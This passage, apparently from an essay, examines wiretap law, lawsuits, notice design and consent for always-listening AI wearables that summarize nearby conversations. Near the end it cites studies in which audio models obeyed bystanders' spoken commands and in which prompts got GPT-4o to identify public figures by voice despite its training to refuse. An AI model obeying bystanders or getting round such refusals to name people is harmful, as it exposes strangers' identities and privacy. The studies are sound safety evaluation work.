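| The owner talks with his friend | Lawful, unless his purpose is a crime or tort | Needs her consent if the conversation is confidential and the device records it |
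| Strangers talk at the next table | Nobody consented, so the strangers need only show a justified expectation of privacy | Probably not confidential if people nearby could easily overhear |
| A guest talks in the owner's home | Lawful while the owner takes part, but probably not if he leaves the device listening without him | Probably needs everyone's consent |
| A detector labels sounds and ignores words | Probably acquires no contents | Probably neither eavesdrops nor records |

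Suppose a friend tells the owner of an always-listening watch that she plans to resign. In New York, where only one party has to consent, he can record the conversation without telling her. In California, he needs her consent if the conversation is confidential. A conversation in a crowded café probably isn't, because someone else might overhear, so California law protects her better in his kitchen. The owner can hardly eavesdrop on a conversation he is part of, so a California case against him would depend on whether his watch records the conversation or only listens to it.

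**Strangers at the next table.** One-party consent does not help the owner here because he is not a party to the conversation. Even in a one-party state, he cannot legally record everything within earshot. If the strangers could reasonably expect that nobody was intercepting their discussion of the biopsy, summarizing it could break federal law in any state.

The owner's best argument is that the strangers spoke at a normal volume a couple of meters from him. They could answer that the espresso machine covered most of their words, and that they would have noticed a neighbor taking notes. Cox's watch picked up details he had not consciously heard, which suggests that a wearable can pick up more than a person in the same seat would. Under *Kee*, it counts in the speakers' favor if hearing their conversation required technology.

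California's exclusion for conversations that others may overhear is a bigger obstacle. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), an undercover reporter with a hidden camera recorded a telephone psychic talking to her at his workplace. The psychic lost his claim under Section 632 because the jury found that he could have expected coworkers to overhear. But the state's supreme court let him keep his claim for the tort of intrusion, because a person can accept being overheard by colleagues without accepting a secret recording by a journalist. This reasoning fits the strangers in the café well, though their case would be weaker because a café, unlike the psychic's office, is open to the public.

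When the owner talks with a guest at home, the federal rule is the same as in the café. Suppose he then goes out to collect dinner and leaves his phone on the kitchen table with a Bee listening. If the guest calls her doctor, nobody in that conversation has consented. She also has a stronger expectation of privacy than she would in a café, because she believes she is alone.

The therapy session that Cox's watch summarized shows why such devices are risky in homes. An owner's main defense would be that he did not mean to record it. Knowing that a home contains a listening device isn't necessarily consent to being recorded. In the Alexa litigation, the judge refused to treat a wife's knowledge that a speaker was activated by its wake word as consent to accidental recordings.

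A sound detector that reports a siren is not reporting a communication. A label such as "speech" reveals only that people talked, which since 1986 has not counted as the contents of a communication. A detector does convey contents if it reports "arguing about money", because that reveals what the argument was about, or if it sends its owner a clip containing speech.

### Listening without keeping a recording

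Apple stresses that its watch processes conversations without giving anyone a recording. Lauren Weinstein, who runs a long-standing mailing list on privacy, thinks this may not be enough to comply with all-party consent laws. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio* (2026), Weinstein notes that these laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording, so they could apply to a watch that listens without everyone's permission.

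The federal definition supports him because it refers to acquisition, not storage. A spy who listens through headphones without recording has still intercepted the conversation. It also doesn't seem to matter whether a person or a machine does the listening. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"* describes interception as using a device to acquire a communication as the communication happens. It relies on *United States v. Turk* (1976), in which a federal appeals court explained that a hidden recorder acquires a conversation when it records it, before anyone plays the tape.

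The other side argues that the spy learns what people said, whereas nobody ever hears the audio in Apple's sealed buffer. Lovejoy (2026), in *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy*, considers this detail important enough that the courts will probably have to settle the matter. Another, more practical objection is that treating every brief capture as interception would mean tens of millions of households intercept conversations all day, because all smart speakers hold a few seconds of speech while they check for a wake word.

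The objection is strong for a buffer that the device overwrites unused, but weak for Siri Recap, which gives the owner a summary of what people said. A summary is information about the substance of a conversation, and deleting the audio afterward does not undo the acquisition. For Live Rewind, the objection is strong only until the owner presses the dial, because nobody can obtain anything from the buffer before then. Afterward, the owner has a transcript.

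Under California law, Apple's design gives owners a better argument, because the eavesdropping law applies only if the watch counts as an amplifying or recording device. The watch doesn't make speech louder, and it keeps sound only briefly. A prosecutor could reply that turning speech into lasting text counts as recording, but courts often resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The closest rulings concern phone calls. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a court found allegations of undisclosed phrase-spotting, AI analysis and sentiment detection by a third party sufficient to state an eavesdropping claim.

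No court has ruled on whether a wearable device intercepts a face-to-face conversation when it summarizes the words and deletes the audio. The text of the federal Wiretap Act favors the people whose conversation the device summarized.

### The suits against Google and Otter.ai

Most lawsuits over AI transcription concern calls and online meetings. Section 631 of California's Penal Code bans wiretapping but does not apply to the participants in a call. A company that transcribes a call for one participant therefore argues that it is only that participant's tool, like a tape recorder on a desk. Plaintiffs reply that the company is a separate listener.

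Judges have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a separate listener. Under the narrower test, a vendor is a separate listener only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the broader one, the capability test, the vendor only has to be able to do so.

In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, callers allege that Google's software for call centers listened to their conversations with other companies' customer service staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint, over a call to Verizon, but allowed the plaintiff to revise it. In February 2025, the court let the revised case proceed under the capability test, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). Under that test, the callers did not have to show that Google had used their words to train its models.

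The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. The plaintiffs had amended their claims, and Google had again asked the court to dismiss them. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' reply that Google cannot rely on consent drawn from the privacy policies of the companies they called.

Another judge in the same district chose the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* in August 2025. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes the case, in which a customer sued over an automated assistant that took pizza orders by phone. Her claims under Sections 631 and 632 survived.

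The capability test helps plaintiffs, who can't inspect a company's servers before they sue. Another argument for the test is that a caller loses control of her words once a company can use them as it likes. But almost any cloud service could misuse the data it handles, so the test may treat ordinary software as eavesdropping.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states have given companies new arguments against the capability test. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, which concerned a shoe company's website chat, the court held that a vendor's ability to read a customer's messages was not enough, because there was no evidence that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). The ruling doesn't directly overrule that test, because it concerned a different part of Section 631 and came at a stage where the plaintiff needed evidence. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory*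 contrasts the test with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the same court held that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm.

**Otter.ai** makes a notetaker that joins online meetings. Plaintiffs suing the company say it got consent only from its account holders, then used everyone's speech to train its models. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed their main claims to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. Doing so would make Otter a third-party eavesdropper even under the narrower test.

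One of the surviving claims is under the federal act, even though each account holder had consented. MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* sets out the plaintiffs' theory that Otter intercepted the meetings to commit the torts of intrusion and conversion (wrongly taking property) by training on people's speech. If this theory ultimately succeeds, one-party consent will offer much less protection to companies that train on what they transcribe.

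According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. The ruling tested only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, and Otter has not lost at trial.

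An Illinois court reached a different result in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. The suit concerned RingCentral, whose phone service used AI to transcribe and analyze patients' calls to dental clinics. In January 2026, the court dismissed the claim under a federal exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Inside Class Actions reports that the court considered the analysis part of the phone service, and the use of call data to improve the AI at least incidental to that service. The plaintiff made no state-law claim. The exception concerns telephone equipment, so it probably would not protect a company whose watch listens to people across a café.

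The pending case closest to a bystander's position is *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026 by a woman who never used Granola's notetaker but says another person in her online meetings did. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, report that she cites Granola's advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." That line helps her case, but Barnes & Thornburg, in *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, expects one-party consent to be a serious obstacle to her federal claim, since the Granola user presumably agreed to the recording.

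### The owner or the manufacturer

AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) concludes that owners bear the burden of complying with state wiretap laws. They are easier targets than Apple because they turned on the feature, chose where to wear the watch and received the summary. Apple can say that it sold a general-purpose device and, like a company that sells tape recorders, is not responsible for every secret recording. Another section of the federal act bans making or selling devices that are primarily useful for secret interception, but a watch has many other uses. A pendant that only records conversations would be a closer case.

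Apple does more, though, than the maker of a tape recorder, who neither receives the tape nor decides which conversation to keep. Apple wrote the software that selects the most audible conversation, and its servers process the condensed text. The federal act also covers anyone who "procures" another person to intercept communications, though applying that to an ordinary product launch would be a stretch.

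The AI transcription cases suggest that a company's use of the data could decide whether it counts as merely the owner's tool. Meta would struggle to argue that it does, because it stores recordings from its glasses by default to improve its products. Apple says that its servers delete Siri Recap data after use and that it cannot read the data. If that is right, Apple has a good defense even under the capability test.

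But the tool argument was designed for a company helping a participant in the conversation. When the watch summarizes a conversation between strangers, its owner is an outsider too. If Apple is his tool, then he is the eavesdropper. That may be correct in law, but blaming its own customers is an unattractive defense for a company. No court has decided how to divide responsibility between the owner and maker of an always-listening wearable.

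### New Hampshire's review

New Hampshire's Department of Justice told 404 Media that its Data Privacy Unit was "actively reviewing" the Apple Watch's always-listening AI features and had contacted Apple about the technology and its implications under state law (Cox, *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*, December 7, 2026). The department declined to comment further because the review was continuing.

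New Hampshire requires everyone's consent. Intercepting a conversation is a misdemeanor if one participant has agreed, as when an owner records a talk with a friend, but a felony if none has, as when the device picks up strangers talking. The Data Privacy Unit also enforces the state's consumer privacy law, so the review may not be limited to wiretapping. The state has not said that Apple or any owner broke the law.

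Cox's other inquiries produced less definite results. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond. An official at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Cox that she had brought up the watch at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff members.

### Voiceprints and European law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints regardless of what the person said. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting one, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but Jodka notes that their attorneys general enforce them. The Illinois claim against Otter is among those Judge Lee allowed to proceed.

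This law could discourage the voice check that would let a watch discard conversations its owner wasn't part of. The watch would compare the voices it hears with a sample of the owner's voice. The owner can sign a release, but the strangers can't. The company might argue that a brief comparison that identifies nobody does not collect a voiceprint. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about numerical "face signatures" that could not identify people. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by exempting voice comparisons used only to discard strangers' speech.

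The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most handling of information about an identifiable person, whether or not the conversation was private. A summary that identifies someone is therefore still covered after the audio is deleted. A company needs a legal basis for processing the information and generally has to tell people that it is doing so. Health information, such as a biopsy result, has extra protection, as does a voiceprint used to identify someone.

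The GDPR exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a man's home security camera fell outside a nearly identical exemption because it also filmed the street. The owner of a watch that summarizes strangers' conversations in a café could lose the exemption for the same reason, and would then have legal duties to those strangers. The exemption never covers the company that provides the service.

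Germany goes further by making it a crime, under Section 201 of its criminal code, to record another person's private speech without authorization, even for someone taking part in the conversation. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. Being part of the conversation would therefore not entitle the owner to record his friend. A separate clause bans using a listening device to overhear private words not meant for the listener. That clause would fit the strangers' case better than the friend's.

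A summarizing watch raises some of the same legal doubts in Germany as in California. The first ban requires a recording of sound, and an owner could argue that holding a few seconds in a buffer is not recording. German courts have also disagreed on whether speech is private when passersby can easily hear it, mainly in cases about people filming the police. Apple won't initially offer the features in the EU, so the first European cases may involve another company's device.

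### Lawful recordings that people would not expect

Suppose a friend tells a device's owner in confidence that she plans to resign. In a state that requires only one party's consent to record, he can lawfully keep a record of what she said, search for it months later and let an assistant add her plan to his calendar. Federal wiretap law also requires consent from only one person in the conversation, and he consented. Under contextual integrity, the information should be used only on the terms on which she shared it. A design can respect those terms even where the law doesn't require it, for instance by keeping what a friend said out of shared calendars unless the owner deliberately adds it.

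The law may also fail to protect the strangers because somebody could have overheard them. The California committee's analysis criticizes this reasoning and quotes the law professor Daniel Solove, who argues that people in public rely on obscurity. They know others are present but don't expect them to pay attention.

Relying on owners to follow the law is also unrealistic. During a single conversation, someone riding the Washington Metro can go from Virginia, where one party's consent is enough to record, to Maryland, where everyone must consent. Lawyers disagree about Siri Recap's legal status, so its owners can hardly be expected to work it out themselves. A company could design for the stricter rule everywhere so that they don't have to.

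These choices will affect the law, because both the federal act and California's depend on what people can reasonably expect. If millions of watches summarize every conversation in range, a judge may eventually decide that anyone who talks in a café should expect it. Those people would then lose their legal protection even though no legislature had voted to remove it.

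## Telling people that a device is listening

Whether it is legal to record a conversation often depends on whether the people in it knew about the device. People who don't see or don't recognize the device rely on its owner or the device itself to tell them. Apple's watch plays a chime for Live Rewind but gives people nearby no sign that Siri Recap is running. Most research on such notices is about the recording lights on camera glasses, which many people find inadequate. Giving notice is harder with microphones because they also pick up people who can't see the device.

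### What people need to know

A complete notice would tell people that a microphone is present, whether it is active, what the device derives from the sound, and how to object. Most existing notices cover only one or two of these.

Guests who see a smart speaker on a shelf can tell that a microphone is there, but they may mistake a pendant with a microphone for jewelry. Even when people recognize a device, they may not be able to tell whether it is active. A letter from the advocacy group Consumer Reports, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a woman who realized during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said that they weren't recording, but the woman had no way to check.

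People can't tell from a light what a device does with the sound. A device that listens for smoke alarms and one that summarizes conversations could both show the same green light, although only the second keeps what people said. Promising to delete the audio may not reassure everyone either. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that listens continuously for words its wearer wants to stop using, and discards the sound immediately. Three of its 12 test users still worried that it might process sensitive speech, even though they knew what it was listening for.

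Nor does a light tell people how to object, or whether objecting would delete anything.

### Whom each kind of notice reaches

| Notice | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | What it can convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Sighted people facing the device, including deaf people | Blind people and anyone out of sight | That the device is active, if people know what the light means |
| Chime | Anyone within hearing, including blind people | Deaf people and anyone who arrives later | That something has just started |
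| Spoken announcement | Hearing people who understand the language, even around a corner | Deaf people and anyone who arrives later | Everything |
| Sign at the door | Sighted people who stop to read it, including deaf people | Blind people and young children | Everything except whether the device is active now |
| Phone notification | People who check their phones, including deaf people and blind people with screen readers | Anyone without a suitable phone | Everything |
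| Signal to nearby devices | People whose own device can receive it, even in another room | Everyone else | Everything, and it can carry an objection back |

A deaf person whose back is turned will notice neither a chime nor a light. A home device can make up for this with a screen or a sign, but a watch or an earbud has much less room for one. A sound also has to reach the people being recorded. *VueBuds* (2026), which describes earbuds with cameras, suggests playing a shutter sound through the earbuds when they take a picture, but the wearer already knows about the picture and people nearby probably wouldn't hear the sound.

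Thakkar, He and colleagues (2022), in *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas*, surveyed 136 users and 123 bystanders on how they want to learn about devices in a home, and concluded that each way of informing them had its own benefits. For example, a change in the room's lighting could inform people without interrupting them.

Bystanders can also send signals to devices. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) tests three ways for them to tell a nearby camera that they don't want to appear in its pictures, and argues that no single one suits every setting. This lets bystanders object directly, but only if they prepare for it and the manufacturer honors the signal. It would also be harder to apply to sound, because the signal wouldn't identify the objector's voice. A camera can blur one face, but a listening device would have to stop listening to everyone or match the objector's voice against a sample.

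### Do people notice the light?

There is little direct evidence on how many bystanders notice a recording light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, discusses a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light. It notes that the study relied on wearers' accounts and did not measure how often bystanders saw the light.

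*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analyzed YouTube videos by people who use wearable AR devices. Owners of Meta's glasses complained that the white recording light was too faint in daylight and that people expect a recording light to be red. *VueBuds* cites earlier research in which bystanders didn't recognize a tap on a pair of glasses as the start of a recording unless the wearer also said something aloud.

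*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, surveyed 293 people in China who answered as bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers who answered as wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the light on camera glasses sufficient. Roughly a third or more of each group made each of the main complaints: the light is too small, bright surroundings make it hard to see, strangers don't know what it means, and the wearer can cover it.

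All the participants had just seen photographs of where the light is and an explanation of what it means, which real bystanders rarely get. The survey collected opinions, so it can't show how many people would miss the light on the street. Most participants also had a university degree.

Sound alerts were popular with both groups, at 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers, but the groups disagreed about what else to add. Bystanders were more interested in phone notifications (41.3% against 24.6%), while wearers were more interested in telling people themselves (59.7% against 34.5%). Wearers probably like this option because it lets them choose when to mention the recording, but that also means bystanders can't count on being told.

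Between 52% and 80% of the bystanders, depending on the setting, said they would avoid the camera, but a microphone still picks up people who have turned away. According to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026), the light on Meta's glasses flashes when the wearer captures a photo or video for the gallery, and newer models turn off the camera if something blocks the light. The light may therefore give no warning when only the microphone is on.

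### California's SB 1130

In February 2026, California state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130, a bill to stop people from secretly recording others with wearable devices. In *Reyes Proposes Clear Protections Against Secret Recordings Using Wearable Technology*, she said that many people do not know that glasses that can record exist. The original bill required explicit consent before a wearable recorded anyone inside a place of business, and banned tools that disable the recording light.

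Lawmakers later narrowed the consent rule to areas where people reasonably expect privacy, such as changing rooms. At the Assembly committee's request, Reyes also added a duty for manufacturers. The final version of SB 1130 would have banned making or selling wearable recorders in the state from 2028 unless they had a light, sound or other indicator "sufficiently prominent so that a reasonable person in the vicinity would be alerted."

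This is a sensible standard because it specifies the result and lets the manufacturer choose the method. A light that can't be seen in sunlight would presumably fail. But the bill accepted either a light or a sound, so a device could have met the standard with only a light, which a blind person would miss, or only a sound, which a deaf person would miss.

The bill also prohibited people from disabling an indicator, and companies from selling tools meant mainly for doing so. Consumer Reports told the committee that some people already offer to disable the light on Meta's glasses for as little as $60. Even the business coalition opposing the bill, led by the trade association TechNet, agreed that those who sell or use tools to disable indicators should be liable, though it found the bill's wording too vague.

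An exemption covered hearing aids, communication devices and other technology that people with disabilities use in daily life. Without it, a deaf person would have had to disclose her disability each time she asked a doctor or shop assistant for explicit consent to caption a conversation. With the exemption, people around her may not know about the captions. That seems acceptable if the captions disappear after she has read them, but less so if the device stores them.

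Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He agreed that reports of invasive recording "demand a legislative response", but objected that the bill defined wearable recorders too broadly, Sataua reports. He wrote that the bill could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences" by including certain smartwatches and other common devices. He added that California already bans recording people without consent in private places.

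Newsom had a point about the definition, which in the version the committee analyzed in July covered anything worn on the body that could record or merely transmit data. TechNet's coalition warned that this would include the headsets restaurant workers use to talk to each other. Newsom's point about existing law is weaker, because a ban on secret recording doesn't require a device to give any sign that it is recording. Smartwatches were arguably a good reason to sign the bill, since the indicator rule might have required Apple to make Siri Recap alert people nearby.

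Reyes replied that the bill would have helped the state respond to the technology's rapid growth (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). Her office did not tell Sataua whether she would try again. Louisiana has passed a law that, with some exceptions, requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking to when they record or transcribe. The law apparently does not require them to tell strangers nearby, such as people at the next table in a café.

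### Guests and hosts

Guests in a home often know too little about its devices to ask the right questions. In interviews with 30 residents and visitors of smart homes, Marky, Prange and colleagues found that visitors had a limited understanding of how devices collect and store information about them.

Owners seem to care about their guests in principle. Schönherr and colleagues cite a study of 116 smart speaker users who were especially protective of recordings of other people, such as guests. However, owners may refuse to accommodate an uncomfortable guest, or may first expect the guest to name a specific concern that they consider valid. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) found this in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, for which they held focus groups with 21 people and then surveyed 386 American adults.

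Guests should not have to justify asking for a listening device to be turned off, because the reason may be what they want to keep private. If a guest had to give a reason, she would have to mention her biopsy while the speaker was still on. One focus group participant drew a better idea, a switch at the front door that turns off every connected device in the home.

Device owners and bystanders may have similar standards for sharing a bystander's data. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked 761 Americans to imagine being either the owner of a device or a bystander, in settings such as an overnight stay with a friend or a job in someone's home, and to rate how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data. Overall, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings depended most on who would receive the data and why. In some of the analyses, people found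 sharing less acceptable from a smart speaker than from a camera.

But Alshehri and Spielman (2022) found that many owners and bystanders want to negotiate in different ways. Who has to raise the subject may therefore be a bigger difficulty than what people consider acceptable. Frik and colleagues cite earlier research that found domestic workers often won't discuss devices with their employers, partly because they fear that doing so would make their employers doubt their honesty.

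Manufacturers leave it to owners to tell people that a device is listening. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the privacy policies of major brands and found that they typically mention bystanders, if at all, in obscure disclaimers that make the owner responsible. The policies gave owners almost no practical help. A company that expects owners to warn their guests could at least provide a guest mode, a printed card or a short announcement for the device to read out.

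### Would constant notices make the device unusable?

Suppose ten customers in a café wear summarizing watches, and each watch chimes when a new conversation starts, six times an hour. A chime would sound every minute on average. Customers couldn't tell whose watch had made the sound, and they would soon stop noticing. A permanent light has the same problem, because people who see it on every wrist learn nothing from it.

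An experiment with permission requests supports this objection. Malkin, Egelman and Wagner called for new ways to limit what a continuously listening assistant can use in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*. They then tested one in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022). They asked 23 pairs of people who knew each other to plan a dinner, a weekend and a vacation over video calls. A researcher played an always-listening assistant and put suggestions, such as recipes and weather forecasts, on a shared screen.

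Before an app could use something a participant had said, the assistant rang a bell and asked for permission. The researchers compared three versions:

- The assistant asked every time.
- Participants could set lasting rules, such as always letting the weather app use locations.
- The assistant asked once or twice per app, then acted as though it had learned what the participants wanted.

After only five minutes, every participant thought being asked every time was too much. The other versions were more popular, but nearly half of the participants were confused about what a lasting rule allowed. A slight majority preferred the version that appeared to learn.

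The researchers also included apps that asked for words they had no reason to use, such as a bedtime story app that interrupted the planning. Participants refused most of these requests but agreed to somewhat less than a quarter, mainly because they weren't paying attention or had got used to agreeing. The test involved only 25 minutes of conversation, so habit might cause far more harm over a year.

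Letting the assistant act freely and having people check afterward doesn't solve the problem either. Many participants liked this idea, but only a minority opened the review screen during the test. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), based on interviews with 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users, likewise found that people rarely used the privacy controls they had.

One answer to the objection is to run a feature only on request if it can't give adequate notice. Malkin and colleagues similarly recommend that people turn on continuous listening for a particular conversation or a short period, and that the assistant otherwise wait for a command. Notices then become rare enough to stand out. The owner also has a natural moment to ask the other people, which he doesn't have when a watch starts by itself. The session should end automatically, because five participants admitted they would forget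 to turn listening off.

A device that runs only on request will miss some conversations people later want to remember, because they can't always tell in advance which ones those will be. The CNN reporter who tested Siri Recap was glad to have notes on a chat with a colleague, but she probably would not have thought to press a button beforehand. Still, she would have lost only a convenience, and her colleague would have had the chance to say no to the device listening.

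The rule also shouldn't apply to every feature. It suits those that store what other people said, such as summaries and transcripts. If these would require constant notices, that is a reason not to have them listen constantly. A feature that listens for smoke alarms is useless if someone has to start it, and it needs little more than a mention in the house rules as long as it keeps no speech. Captions for a deaf owner should start without delay.

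### Notice is not consent

A notice tells people that a device is listening, but they consent only if they are free to refuse. A cleaner may know that her client's speaker is listening and have no practical way to object. The law may still treat her silence as agreement.

In *More than just informed*, Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked 360 people about data collection in smart homes, varying six aspects of consent, including whether people had enough information, could change their minds and agreed freely. Every aspect affected how acceptable participants found the data collection, but removing free choice reduced acceptability the most. Participants considered the device's owner most responsible for obtaining consent.

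Frik and colleagues also varied how open the owner was about the device and its use of data. The owner's openness made no statistically significant difference to how acceptable participants found the sharing. It may have had an effect too small for the survey to detect, but the result gives companies little reason to think that people will accept an unwelcome use of their data because it was disclosed.

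Silence is especially hard to interpret at work. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 35% of bystanders said they would simply accept a colleague recording a meeting with camera glasses, compared with 10% to 15% in most other settings. The researchers suspect that workplace relationships discourage people from resisting. If so, a device that treats silence as consent would collect more data from people who don't feel able to object than from anyone else.

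### A guest arrives

Suppose the owner from the café has a device in his living room that summarizes conversations, and it is running when his friend comes to dinner. She rings the doorbell at 7:00. The device already recognizes doorbells, so it pauses. Once she is inside, it makes an announcement:

"A device in this room has been summarizing conversations. It is now paused and will restart only if everyone agrees. If it restarts, your host can read the summaries for seven days, and anyone can stop it with the white button by the door."

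This takes about 18 seconds and covers all four points. The same text appears on a small screen above the button, in case a guest is deaf. The host may prefer to say it himself while he takes the guest's coat. The title of *You offer privacy like you offer tea* (2022) suggests the right tone. The paper draws on interviews with 21 device owners and a survey of 264 people about being guests.

The friend can agree, agree for part of the evening, or refuse. If she says nothing, the device stays off, so she doesn't have to object to her host's face. She can also agree at first, then press the button to pause the device before she talks about her job, without giving a reason. Her host will see a gap in his notes, and since only the two of them are in the room, he will know she made it.

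If the device heard the doorbell, it has only a few seconds of the visitor's speech, in a buffer that it overwrites. But if her host left the door open for her and doesn't remember the device until 7:04, she may already have spoken several hundred words. Until she answers, the notes from that time should stay on the device, and it should not send them to a server or add anything to a calendar. If she refuses, it should delete the audio, the transcript and any summary.

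The device can't determine exactly when she came in, so it should delete too much rather than too little, perhaps everything since 6:50. The host then loses some notes on his own phone call, which is a fair consequence of leaving the device on. If a server has already received any of the text, as might happen with a product that works like Siri Recap, the device has to delete that copy too and confirm that it has done so.

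A guest might agree at 7:05 to let the device listen, then change her mind at 9:00. A button should let her delete the last ten minutes or the whole visit. This works only for notes that are still on the device or its server. The device can't recall a summary the host has already emailed, so it should delay any sharing until the guests have left.

If a second guest rings at 8:30, the device pauses again and repeats the announcement. SB 1130 would not have required any of this, because its consent rule covered places of business and its indicator rule covered wearables. A host could still ignore the procedure and record the dinner on his phone, but the design is for the more common host who means no harm and has forgotten that the device is on.

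## Requests an assistant should refuse

A guest can press the button by the door to stop the device from listening, but the owner can still ask about anything it has already picked up. Strangers in a café have no such button, so their last protection is how the assistant responds to the owner's request. It can answer fully, answer in part, ask the owner a question first, or decline. The right choice depends on whose information the answer would reveal, why the owner might want it, and how much the assistant can find out about the owner.

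### Who is asking

An assistant usually has only the account name, the speaker's voice and the wording of the request. It can't determine the speaker's motive from these, since a worried husband and a jealous one can ask the same question. Often it can't even tell whether the speaker is the owner.

*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tests whether models ignore commands from bystanders, using 400 scripted cases. In each case, the wearer of a device talks for a while, and then either the wearer or a bystander gives a command in the same words. The model should carry out the wearer's command and ignore the bystander's. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored only 7% of the bystanders' commands. The best of the six models, Kimi-Audio, ignored 14%, but it also chose the right action for only 53% of the wearer's commands, so it probably ignored some bystanders' commands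 because it failed to understand them.

After further training, a Qwen model ignored 91.3% of bystanders' commands and still chose the right action for every command from a nearby wearer. But the bystander's synthetic voice always sounded farther away than the wearer's, and when the wearer's voice was made to sound distant, the trained model did not respond 60% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could tell apart two people sitting side by side.

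In a home, one person may confide in a shared assistant and another may ask about it hours later. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 7,107 such dialogues in English and Chinese. When the first speaker had asked to keep the matter between them, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided whom to tell 76% of the time in English. When it had to work out for itself that something was private, such as a worry about medical results, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

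Gemini 2.0 Flash did even worse on the unprompted secrets, at 55%. It reached 85% when the researchers gave it text with the speakers labeled, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in processing the voices. Until models improve at this, an assistant should not reveal someone's secret based on a guess about who is asking.

### "Did the smoke alarm ring?"

An assistant asked whether an alarm rang should answer a guest as readily as the owner, because the answer benefits everyone in the building and reveals nothing that anyone would want to hide. If it found nothing, it should say that it detected no alarm, because one may have rung without the device recognizing it. It doesn't need to play a clip, which might contain speech.

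A follow-up such as "Who turned it off?" needs more care, because the answer would reveal who was at home. But refusing the original question because the microphone also picked up voices would put people at risk without protecting anyone's privacy.

### "Who is that speaking?"

A blind owner may want to know who has just come into the room. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a memory assistant for people living independently, notes that who said something is often the key to finding it again. But a stranger has good reason to stay anonymous, because a name can be enough to find someone's employer or address.

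OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the risks and safety tests of GPT-4o, an early model that processed sound directly. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people from their voices alone, but to answer if the content of the recording identified the speaker. It could also name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln when anyone says "four score and seven years ago", but it should not name a celebrity who says a random sentence. Training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98% and reduced wrong refusals from 30% to 17% of the questions the model should have answered.

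A different prompt could get around the refusals. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on recent clips of 12 public figures, leaving out clips whose speaker it could identify from the transcript. With the paper's prompts, GPT-4o refused at most 16% of the clips of any one person. When it answered, it named Donald Trump correctly every time, Barack Obama 64% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 12% of the time. A model that has learned famous voices probably couldn't identify the friend in the café, but a device that stored voiceprints could learn to recognize her over a few lunches.

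OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July for a newer generation of voice models, gives less detail about this problem. Testers tried to get the models to identify speakers and sensitive traits, but the card includes no separate score for either. It reports scores of 0.96 and 0.97 for GPT-Live-1 on two difficult sets of prompts about personal data, but does not specify whether the prompts included questions about voices.

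OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and from monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorization. A product that used OpenAI's models to name strangers in a café by their voices would presumably break both rules.

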